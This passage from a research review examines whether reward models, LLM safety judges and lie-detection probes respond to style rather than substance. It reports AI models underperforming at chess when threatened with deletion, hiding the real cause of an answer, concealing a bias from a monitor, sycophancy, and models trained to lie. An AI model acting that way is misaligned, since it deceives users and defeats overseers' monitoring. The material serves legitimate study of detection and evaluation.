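The researchers then tested the models on texts that one criterion forbids and another allows. For example, someone who asks how to get away with murder shows harmful intent, but the question contains no instructions. When intent and instructions conflicted in this way in real chatbot conversations, the four models got both verdicts right between 6% and 17% of the time. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. The models did worse because they often gave the same verdict under both criteria. This fits the finding by Alloula and colleagues that judges seldom adapt to an unfamiliar definition of safety, although the 13 judges in that study could use new information in the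 prompt.

The reference labels in this experiment are estimates. GPT-4.1 rated each text on six features, and fixed thresholds turned the ratings into labels. The majority of five human annotators agreed with 98% of the labels for instructions but only 82% of those for wording, so some apparent false alarms may be labelling errors. Intent and instructions are also both kinds of content, so a model could confuse them without being swayed by tone. Zhang and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence that models apply policies loosely than that they judge style.

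### Dialect

Early hate-speech classifiers flagged harmless African American English far more often than other English. Recent filters still respond to dialect, but not all in the same direction. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested three filters that screen text prompts for image generators. They used GPT-5.4 to translate each of 4,616 prompts from standard American English into five other varieties of English.

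NSFW-T, a small open classifier, flagged 16% of the harmless prompts in standard American English, 44% in Chicano English, 32% in African American English and 8% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service caught fewer of the harmful prompts in African American English (27%) and Jamaican English (25%) than in standard American English (30%). A third filter, LatentGuard, caught more of them in African American English (52%) than in standard American English (37%). Catching more harmful prompts is an improvement, but the difference shows that the wording affected the score.

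Unfamiliar spelling could have caused these gaps, so Kim and colleagues compared each dialect with random typing errors that changed the text's numerical representation by the same amount. After they subtracted the effect of the typing errors, the largest remaining gap was 28 percentage points. They also trained new versions of NSFW-T, and training on an equal mix of the six varieties removed the bias.

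The main doubt is that the translations may change more than the dialect. In one published example, GPT-5.4 replaced "exhausted" with a phrase that includes a mild swear word, and a filter could react to that word instead of the dialect. The researchers checked the translations by having another model turn them back into standard English and comparing the results with the originals. This check could miss an added swear word if the second model dropped it.

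These filters also differ from chat guards, for which there is less evidence. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite earlier work in which LLM judges identified toxic text inconsistently across dialects. Reward models have a related weakness. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that these models predicted human preferences 4% less accurately on average for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream English.

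### Which view the results favour

Some judges agree closely with people even when the form of the text varies a lot. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (August 2026), Zhou, Yao and colleagues checked Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge of replies to differently worded harmful requests. A human annotator labelled 185 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. Cohen's kappa for agreement on whether a reply gave usable harmful help (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.86 overall, 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for text that mixed the two. A phrase-matching program labelled fewer than 1% of the study's replies unsafe and missed most of the harmful ones, so the judge must have relied on more than stock phrases.

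The agreement with people makes it hard to argue that current judges respond mainly to style. But it doesn't prove that a judge ignores style, as critics of such comparisons have argued. The check also had only one annotator.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the evidence favours the local-fault view. Text that misled one judge did not mislead others, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a type of guard used in deployment, resisted all nine additions. But users can't tell which judge is weak without testing it, and the story rewrites suggest that a short list of added sentences is too easy a test. The surface view has more support for specialised filters, where alarming words and dialect still cause many errors. None of these experiments trained a model against the classifier, so they don't test the training-pressure view.

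## Do reward models and quality judges put style above correctness?

Longer replies accounted for most of the reward gained in training on two of the three kinds of task studied in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The study trained a language model against reward models for each kind of task and compared its replies before and after. On WebGPT's open-ended questions, the average reply grew from 100 to 230 tokens. The study sorted replies into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. These rises made up only 2% of the total gain, and the shift to longer replies made up the other 98%. Length accounted for 73% of the gain for conversations and 47% for technical questions.

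The 98% figure is shaky, because replies from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, leaving few of similar length to compare. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the figure was 85%. The calculation also counts any useful information in longer replies as an effect of length. In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a score based only on length. The resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, nearly matching the 58% achieved with the learned reward. Language models judged these comparisons in place of human readers and may themselves have favoured longer replies. But picking the longest of eight replies from the starting model won only 48%, although those replies were even longer, so training on length must have changed something else too.

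A year later, Liu, Yao and colleagues used RM-Bench to test nearly 40 reward models directly on correctness. Skywork-Reward averaged 70.1%, despite its below-chance score on the Hard split. Reward models have improved since then. On RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark that mostly asks for the best of four replies, Fein and colleagues found that a current Skywork model scored 89% and an older one from the OpenAssistant project scored 26%. Researchers still use RM-Bench's Hard split to test for reliance on style, as in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). But a higher Hard score doesn't necessarily mean that a reward model judges correctness better, because it can gain on Hard items just by coming to prefer plain answers. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), existing corrections raised accuracy on the Hard split but consistently lowered it on the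 Easy split, where the right answer has the more attractive style.

### Three claims about style

The statement that a reward model "judges style" can mean any of the following:

- Style has some effect, so the score changes when only the style changes.
- Style outweighs correctness, so a wrong answer in an attractive style beats a right answer in an unattractive one.
- Style explains most of the score, so most of the variation between replies' scores comes from style.

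A simple model shows how far apart these are. Suppose the difference in reward between two replies is the sum of a content effect and a style effect, which are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations c and s. Then

style's share of the variance = s² / (c² + s²)

share of pairs in which style reverses the order = arctan(s / c) / π

| Test pairs | c | s | Style's share of the variance | Pairs that style reverses |
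|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers of clearly different quality | 3 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Answers that differ by a subtle error | 0.5 | 1 | 80% | 35% |

Both rows describe the same reward model, with the same sensitivity to style. The first claim is true in both rows, but the third is true only for the second set of pairs. Figures for the second and third claims therefore depend as much on the test set as on the reward model.

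### Length and hedging

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: an older one from OpenAssistant, built on the small DeBERTa network, and four newer ones from Skywork and the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). To test the effect of length, they used school mathematics problems, where a solution can grow longer without becoming more correct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one right and one wrong solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. Llama then padded the right solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model unaffected by length should prefer the right solution to the wrong one equally often with or without the padding.

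The last column of the table comes from a separate test on four sets of questions. The researchers put a short expression of doubt in front of the right answer and measured how much less often that answer beat a wrong answer stated directly.

| Reward model | Right solution beats wrong one | Padded right solution beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points |
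| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points |

The OpenAssistant model could not distinguish right solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but chose the right solution 84% of the time once it was padded, so it was evidently responding to length. The four newer models had the opposite bias. Padding lowered their accuracy by 7.5 to 25 points, and AllenAI's model did little better than guessing on padded solutions. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers overcorrecting when they curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. Another possible cause is that the small model introduced mistakes or confusing steps while padding, which a good reward model should penalise. All the newer models still scored the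 padded right solution above the wrong one more often than not.

The overcorrection may be limited to padding. On the varied replies in RewardBench 2, the same four models scored longer replies higher, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47 (0.61 for the OpenAssistant model). Those replies answer different questions and differ in substance, so the correlation could be entirely legitimate. When the researchers compared 64 replies to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged only about 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. A reward model's scores can therefore rise with length across a benchmark, barely correlate with it among answers to one question, and fall when a proof is padded, so a single figure for "length bias" doesn't describe such a model well.

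The results on hedging are worse, with accuracy falling by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the right answer was hedged. In 15 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, the direct wrong answer scored higher than the hedged right one more than half the time. On multiple-choice mathematics, Skywork-Llama 8B gave the hedged right answer the higher score only 26.5% of the time.

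In nearly every case, the reward models scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one, although a hedge should raise a wrong answer's score. Skywork-Llama 8B favored the unhedged wrong answer at least 90% of the time on all four question sets. An inability to tell right answers from wrong ones doesn't fully explain this, because it would give a model no reason to reward confidence in either. In a related test, the reward models in effect labeled each answer as low, medium or high confidence. The correlation between the label and the answer's correctness was at most 0.35 for any model, and about zero for the OpenAssistant model.

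The test answers were single short sentences, so the hedge made up much of the text. One hedge in a page of explanation would presumably matter less. The finding is still important for honesty, because a model trained on these rewards would get higher rewards for sounding certain, whether or not it was right.

Fein and colleagues also found two weaknesses related more to the prompt than to the reply's style. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the model preferred the reply that agreed with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions also depended on the position of the correct option, slightly for some models and heavily for the OpenAssistant model.

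### Familiar writing styles

Reward models learn from replies written by particular language models, and may come to favour the way those models write. To measure this, Fein and colleagues calculated how predictable each reply y was to a language model m, given the prompt x:

s_m = log P_m(y | x) / (length of y in bytes)

Common phrases are predictable to every language model, so the study subtracted the median figure for nine other models from model m's figure. The difference is high when a reply is especially typical of model m. The study then correlated this difference with the reward across 4,800 replies by 24 language models.

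The average correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value for all five reward models, old and new, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in reward ranks. For individual language models, the correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variation, and some were negative. These figures may overstate the effect of style because content was not held fixed. If one family of models writes better answers, a reward model should prefer replies typical of that family.

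*LegalRewardBench* (2026) checked for self-preference on legal questions, using cases where the model acting as the reward model had also written one of the candidate replies. It compared how often the model picked its own reply with how often the reference label pointed to that reply. The difference was small enough that self-preference was not a dominant source of error. Reward models probably do favor familiar writing, but too weakly to explain most of their choices.

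### Where models and people disagree

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared how models and human readers judged replies that varied in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. They had GPT-4o build pairs of replies by RATE's double-rewrite method, exaggerating one feature at a time. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) evaluated the same pairs.

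On average, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The reward models conflicted with the majority more than 50% of the time for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time for lists, which people liked about as much as the models did. Soumik's two annotators, by contrast, had only a slight preference for formatted text. Because these results differ, a model's preference for lists isn't necessarily an error. The LLM judges chose the flattering reply about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

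The 39.4% figure includes disagreement among the people themselves. Suppose each reader independently prefers the plain version with probability 0.6. The majority of three readers will then prefer it with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. A model that always chose the plain version would predict people as well as possible but still disagree with the majority on 35% of pairs. The direction of the disagreement is more informative. On average across the five exaggerated features, having more of the feature correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's choices (+0.36).

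Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two replies used a list, that reply was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, 54.4% of the time. They conclude that the models amplify small imbalances in the data.

The amplification may be partly an effect of counting wins. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 54.4% preference corresponds to a reward bonus of only about 0.18, but even a small bonus decides every comparison between otherwise equal texts, as with the apologies added to identical replies. A model that had learned the imbalance exactly could therefore favour jargon in far more than 54.4% of matched pairs. The training data are a plausible source of these biases, and retraining with counterexamples reduced the average conflict with people, but counting wins doesn't measure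 how much each bias changes the reward.

### Judges of general quality

Feuer and colleagues made the strongest claim about LLM judges, that they put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. They studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They asked each judge for an overall preference and a separate verdict on each of five criteria. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

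The correlation of 0.999 may overstate the influence of style. The same judge gave every verdict, so when it liked an answer overall, it may have raised the style score to match. The correlation also compares whole models, and better-trained models tend to improve in several ways together, which is presumably why the correlation for correctness was also high, at 0.88.

The researchers got more direct evidence by altering one model's answers and measuring how far its score fell. Changing one important fact in each answer reduced the score by 13%, shortening the answers as much as possible reduced it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone reduced it by 96%. But the changes were not of equal size, because sarcasm affected every sentence while the error affected one fact, which the judge, GPT-4o-mini, may not have detected. Heavy shortening probably removed content as well.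 The experiment shows that this judge penalised a very unpleasant tone more than a single mistake, which is a serious fault in a test of accuracy. It doesn't show how the judge would weigh a mild difference in tone against an error it had detected.

Feuer and colleagues also compared the judge's scores with results on 19 benchmarks that have known answers. They further trained three models, which had already learned from example conversations, on preference data. The table shows how many points each measure changed.

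| Data for the first round | Judge's score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The judge's score rose in every case while world knowledge fell, so anyone using the score to track factual knowledge would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Safety fits the argument less well, since it improved slightly in two cases and by 5 points in the case where the judge's score rose most. World-knowledge tests also measure general factual recall, not whether the answers shown to the judge were correct. A model could score lower on those tests and still give better answers to the questions the judge graded.

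Human votes also diverged from fixed benchmarks, though less than the automatic judge's scores did. Among eight leading models, scores from Arena-Hard's judge had correlations of 0.51 and 0.40 with two collections of standard benchmarks, while human votes on Chatbot Arena had correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. The researchers caution against applying their results to all judge benchmarks, because they analysed only one.

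### Research ideas in different styles

Research proposals are harder to judge because there is no answer key for which ideas are good. Ji and colleagues (August 2026) therefore tested judges on 15 versions of each research idea. Two people checked a sample of the restyled versions and found the scientific substance intact in roughly 93% and the quality unchanged in roughly 90%. The lowest rate of unchanged quality was 82.5%, for the version that combined grand claims, stress on novelty and talk of applications.

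Four general-purpose judges, averaged over three conditions that differed in the background literature supplied, recognised the better substance in 50.4% of pairs. When a sound idea in plain language faced a hollow or flawed one in persuasive language, they gave the sound idea the higher score 55.4% of the time. The averages hide enormous differences between judges. With no background literature, the results were:

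| Judge | Recognised better substance | Preferred plain, sound idea to persuasive, weak one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 86% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 1% |

The smallest judge did best, and a larger model from the same family did much worse. Ties may explain part of this, because a judge gets credit only if it gives the better idea a strictly higher score. A judge that often gives two ideas the same score will do badly even if it doesn't score the worse one higher. In one condition, OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, gave the idea with better substance a higher score in 0% of pairs, and style hardly affected its scores. This suggests that it gave nearly every idea the same scores.

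Part of the sensitivity to style was also legitimate. The judges scored each idea on novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity, and restyling changed the clarity score most, by 1.185 points on average. A wordy description may be less clear. The feasibility score changed second most, by 0.702 points, which is harder to defend because describing an idea differently doesn't make it more or less feasible.

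Style only slightly affected which ideas ranked highest. Restyling changed 4.6% of the membership of the top five ideas and 15.9% of the top 30. Changes to substance or logic moved ideas by 2.9 places on average, compared with 1.9 for rhetorical changes. The largest shifts, of 3.7 places, came from versions that mixed several changes, most of which altered both style and substance.

### When content decides

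The best evidence that content can outweigh style comes from *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026), which tested two of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had studied, Skywork-Llama 8B and Skywork-Qwen 8B. The test used 799 requests for advice on subjects such as medicine, money and home repairs, each with a sound reply and a plausible but harmful one. The two kinds of reply were nearly equal in length, averaging 179 and 174 tokens. Neither reward model ever preferred the harmful reply.

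Skywork-Llama 8B scored the sound advice about 37 points higher on average. In a comparison test, Puri and Prakash gave it pairs of sound medical replies, one more polite than the other. The average difference was about 1 point, and the model chose the more polite reply only 40% of the time. The polite replies were also longer, more hedged and less specific, so opposing effects may have cancelled out. But a model that mainly judged tone seems unlikely to produce a gap of 37 points in one test and 1 in the other.

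Puri and Prakash then trained the reward models to prefer harmful replies, a stricter test of what the models can learn from content. They used 1,000 pairs from one subject, either medicine or finance, and labelled the harmful reply as the better one. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the sound and harmful replies separately so that they wouldn't be obvious opposites. The two kinds of reply were closely balanced in length and hedging, and any remaining differences slightly favoured the sound replies. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the test pairs, so a reward model that had only learned a quirk of DeepSeek's writing should have failed on them.

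Skywork-Llama 8B preferred the harmful reply in 87.6% of the test pairs after training on medical advice and in 97.6% after training on financial advice. The preference extended to the seven subjects not in its training data. The model could not have learned this from length or hedging, so it must have learned something that harmful medical and financial advice shares with harmful advice on relationships or home repairs.

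That common element may be partly tone. Puri and Prakash note that their harmful replies tended to be the more reassuring ones. As a control, they trained Skywork-Llama 8B to prefer politeness, using pairs in which both replies were sound. It then preferred the harmful reply in 9.5% of the test pairs, up from zero. The polite training replies contained more hedges, as did the harmful test replies, and the trained model had become more sensitive to hedging. Training on a harmless style preference can therefore produce a few errors about harm, but it can't account for figures near 90%.

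The harmful advice was also meant to be plainly bad to anyone who knew the subject, which made the content unusually easy to judge. The models learned something narrower than harm in general, since their accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 fell by at most about 12 points.

### Which claims the data support

The first claim is well supported. Length and hedging affected the scores of every reward model that Fein and colleagues tested when the answer's correctness was held fixed, and restyling research ideas changed judges' scores for them. The more polished text doesn't always score higher, as the penalty for padding shows.

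Reward models put style above correctness under some conditions. Skywork-Llama 8B never preferred harmful advice in 799 attempts, but in mathematics it usually preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged right one. It puts style above correctness when the error is hard for it to detect, as in RM-Bench's example about Schrödinger's cat, or when the difference in style is large compared with the rest of the reply.

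The third claim has the weakest support. Singhal and colleagues came close to showing it for the rewards gained in training on WebGPT, but their method counted useful detail as length, and their reward models were much weaker than current ones. Feuer and colleagues found a near-perfect correlation, but it depends on a judge grading its own reasons. In current reward models, length explains about 1% of the variation among replies to one prompt if the correlation is 0.10, and similarity to a particular language model's writing explains about 1% on average. Nobody has measured the combined share of all style features, which would be larger. But these figures are far from "most", and a model that responded mainly to style could not have separated sound from harmful advice without error.

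The second claim matters most when a reward model is used for training. Training typically compares several replies from one model to the same prompt. These replies often share the same facts and mistakes, so style has more influence on which one the reward model prefers.

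## Do deception detectors find deception or only what looks like it?

Researchers can test a safety judge by keeping the harmful content fixed and changing the tone around it. They can't test a deception detector the same way, because the words of a reply don't determine whether it is deceptive. Two models can deny having a hidden goal in identical words, and only a model that believes it has one is lying. A lie also stops being deceptive if a researcher has the model recite the same words as a line in a play. Researchers therefore need to base their labels on something other than the text of the reply, and they disagree about what that should be.

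### Why researchers dispute the labels

Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome. This excludes honest mistakes and behaviour that misleads people without any plan behind it. They adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect's body fools predators, but the insect does nothing to bring this about. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. Only the bluff is strategic, and it can take experiments to tell a bluff from a habit. If a dog keeps whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it, the dog is probably acting from habit.

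Language models raise the same question. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. The summaries alone don't show whether it planned to hide its reasons or simply acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people.

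Role-play makes labelling harder still. MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, puts models under pressure to contradict facts they have been given or already know. One of its prompts casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the President a false assurance, but it also wrote stage directions about its rigid posture and steady gaze. MASK counts the reply as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt the model was trying to fool anyone, since it seems to have treated the prompt as an exercise in writing fiction. When they told the model it could stop role-playing, it nearly always dropped the character.

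A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and then had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If Gemini came to believe the prompt, it was mistaken about its identity rather than lying, and a lie detector would be right not to flag its answer.

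One way around these problems is to ignore intent and ask only whether the model states something it believes to be false. This is easier to define, but it still requires knowing what the model believes, and it leaves unclear whether fiction counts. Another is to take labels from the model's written reasoning, where the model sometimes states a plan to deceive. Those labels are usually clear, but every lie in the test set then comes with incriminating text, so a detector that recognises only such text would pass. Labels tend to be most reliable when the transcript shows that the model is lying, and in those cases a detector can succeed without knowing what the model believes.

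### Honest text that looks deceptive

Much of this research builds on two activation probes that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, published in 2025. Both read the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. One learned from factual statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The other learned from short scenes in which a character has a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues ran both on their sets of honest replies that look deceptive:

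| Honest test set | Probe trained on instructions | Probe trained on role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only" games, counterfactuals, reciting a line | 87–100% flagged | 87–100% flagged |
| A medieval peasant's beliefs | 4% flagged | 96% flagged |
| An alien's remarks, paraphrase, translation | Under 36% flagged | Under 36% flagged |

The instruction-trained probe flagged only 4% of the replies in which a peasant says false things about the world, so falsehood alone did not trigger it. This counts against explaining the sarcasm and games results as detection of false statements. The low figures for the alien are less informative, because the alien sometimes tells the truth. In one published example, it correctly names Russia as the largest country on Earth.

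The most useful comparison is between recited, paraphrased and translated lies, because Gupta and colleagues made all three from the same deceptive replies. The probes flagged most of the lies when an actor recited them, but far fewer when a writing assistant reworded them or a translator put them into Spanish. This suggests that the probes respond more to a deceptive character or scene than to the false claim itself. Averaging scores over the whole reply could also contribute to the difference. In the published example, the assistant adds a short introduction before its paraphrase and a harmless sentence of comment after it, which could lower the average.

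The exact rates depend on where the threshold is set. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the code released for setting the Apollo probe's threshold. The original work reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false positive rate of 1%, but after the correction it caught 73.2%. If the stress tests used the released threshold, their false positive rates are probably too high, but a lax threshold would not explain why one probe flagged 96% of the peasant's replies and the other flagged 4%. Gupta and colleagues also caution that their results for these two probes may not hold for other designs, training data or models.

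### New kinds of lie

The Apollo probes were trained partly on statements that researchers had scripted for the model. Detectors might do better if trained on lies that models produced themselves. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested this idea with about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings.

The researchers first asked a model a question neutrally and recorded its answer, then asked again under pressure and looked for contradictions. In one setting, a model that could find the winning chess move chose a worse one after reading that its developers would delete it if it played too well. In another, the researchers showed the model examples in which a star marked the right answer, then put the star on a wrong one. The model chose the starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star. GPT-5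 checked the candidate lies using the full background information, which changed about a quarter of the labels.

The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect whether a reply was a lie, training on half the types of lie and testing on the other half. On the types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it reached only 0.70–0.75, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Neither longer training nor combining more datasets closed the gap. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, which would be surprisingly few for learning a general concept of lying but could be enough for learning what a few settings look like.

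Detectors trained on some forms of sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion) worked fairly well on others. Training on cases where a model denied being able to do a task with ASCII text also helped detectors recognise deliberate mistakes in chess. But training on factual lies did not help with role-play, and detectors trained on other types of lie almost never recognised deliberate underperformance. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did. However, their best example is ambiguous, because the ASCII and chess tasks both involve hiding an ability and so are also similar in substance.

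Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure:

- The model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. If the process that writes the justification has no information about the star's influence, the model is inventing a plausible reason, not hiding the real one. A detector built from the same model can't report what the model doesn't know.
- Some of the labelled lies may be reflexes. A model that isn't confident may give way to the user because of how the question is framed, without choosing to mislead. The labels for one form of sycophancy were especially unstable, with 46% changing when GPT-5 checked them.
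- The pressure may have changed the model's beliefs. A model playing a company spokesperson may hold different beliefs while in character, in which case the detector learned to recognise a change of context.

In the last two explanations, faulty labels cause much of the gap. Random labelling errors can't account for all of it, because they would also have lowered the score on familiar lies, which reached 0.95. Errors that follow a different pattern in each setting could, because a detector can learn the pattern in one setting and then fail in the next.

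Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 without fine-tuning when asked whether a reply was a lie. Models of all sizes did better when the question was about "the AI in this conversation" than when it was about themselves, possibly because a model playing a character avoids breaking the role. The high score shows that a capable reader can recover most of these labels, but not that it detects intent. Another language model, GPT-5, checked the labels, and the two models may share ideas about what a lie looks like. In samples of ten, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all the sycophancy cases but only seven of the cases involving misleading explanations.

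### When the training text doesn't match

A detector can also fail on a familiar kind of lie if the text comes from a different source. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) at the non-profit FAR.AI measured this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, while testing a way to train more honest models. An expensive, reliable labeller judged the replies that a probe flagged, and a cheap labeller, which plausible lies could fool, judged the rest.

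The researchers simulated both labellers with fixed rewards of 2 for a lie that the probe missed, 1 for a true reply and −1 for a lie that it caught. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeller with these rewards chooses a missed lie over a true reply 73% of the time and a caught lie over a true reply 12% of the time. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used it to train a language model.

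With a probe that caught 99% of the lies in the training data, 34% of the replies from the smallest trained Llama model (1 billion parameters) were lies that the probe missed. This fell to 14% for the largest (405 billion parameters), and the Qwen models showed a similar trend. But 14% is still high, because if the largest model's lies had resembled those in the training data, the probe would have missed only about 1% of them, and at most about 1% of all its replies would have been undetected lies.

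The researchers also replaced the probe's training data. The main task, DolusChat, pairs true and false replies to questions about facts in the prompt. They trained other probes on MASK or on a set of simple true and false statements and used them on the DolusChat replies. The table shows how many honest replies each probe flagged at a threshold that caught 90% of the lies:

| Probe's training data | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
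|---|---|---|
| DolusChat, the same task | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK or simple statements | 3.7–14% | 43–67% |

For every 1,000 honest Qwen replies, the expert would have to review 19 with the matched probe and between 430 and 670 with the others. The researchers set each threshold to catch the same share of lies on the DolusChat data, so the mismatched probes were worse at separating lies from honest replies, and badly placed thresholds can't explain the gap. But subject and setting changed along with style. The MASK and simple-statement sets are also small, with about 1,000 and 612 examples, so some of the loss could come from having less training data.

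Changing who writes the replies comes closer to isolating style. DolusChat's replies are terse, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also had the model under training write its own true and false replies to the same prompts, in a style closer to its normal one. When set to catch most lies, a probe trained on DolusChat's replies flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's honest replies. Training the probe on the model's own replies reduced these false positives. Style is one likely cause, but a model's activations may also differ between writing a lie and processing one that someone else wrote.

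### Larger models and trained liars

Detectors are generally more accurate on more capable models. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested four detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The models answered general-knowledge questions, sometimes under a system prompt that led them to lie. For all four detectors, accuracy rose with the model's score on a general capability index, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

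Every lie in that test followed a prompt designed to produce one, so a detector could score well by recognising the effect of the prompt. To get lies without such a prompt, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something. One type treated the user as a woman, choosing feminine word forms when translating into French, but said it did not know the user's gender when asked. The comparison questions, which it answered honestly, had the same form, such as whether it knew the user's age.

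The table gives median results for three of the detectors. The first is an Apollo-type probe. The second reads the model's activations while the model answers "did you lie?", and the third uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
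|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-type probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

At its set threshold, the Apollo-type probe did little better than guessing. But its AUROC of 0.75 shows that its scores still partly distinguished lies from other replies, so it failed partly because the threshold didn't suit the new replies.

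Cooney and colleagues then used system prompts to give ordinary models the hidden belief about gender. The Apollo-type probe and the unrelated questions did badly there too, so the cause was this kind of denial rather than the training. The "did you lie?" probe stayed at 0.85, which suggests that the training had changed whatever it was detecting.

A language model that read the trained liars' reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The test favoured it, because the researchers kept only replies whose reasoning revealed that the model believed the opposite of what it said. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this check is circular, because showing what a model secretly believes is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on liars that some method can already catch. If they skip the check, they may test detectors on models that aren't lying.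 In seven families of earlier models trained to deceive, Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

### Do probes read intent?

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) interpret probes more favourably in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They argue that probes of the Apollo type track the intent to deceive, not the content of a reply. The training examples pair one factual statement with two instructions, such as pretending to be an honest person or a deceptive one. The researchers insert the statement into the model's reply and discard the activations for its last five tokens. For example, the probe might learn from "The blue whale is the" without the word that makes the sentence true or false. Since the words of the reply are the same under both instructions, the probe can't use them to tell honest examples from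 deceptive ones.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the set of facts, the network layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, and the set of facts explained 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. One interpretation is that the probes had not learned about particular subjects, since changing the facts should then have mattered more.

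The variance figures don't establish that the probes detect intent. How much a factor explains depends on how widely the researchers vary it. The instructions described different kinds of dishonesty, while the facts were all short statements, so a large difference was likely whether or not the probes detected intent. The design rules out the reply's wording as a cue during training, but not the instruction. In the training data, the intent to deceive can't be separated from a prompt that mentions deception, so a probe that recognised the effect of such a prompt would fit the data perfectly. The model also hasn't chosen what to say, because the researchers supplied the statement.

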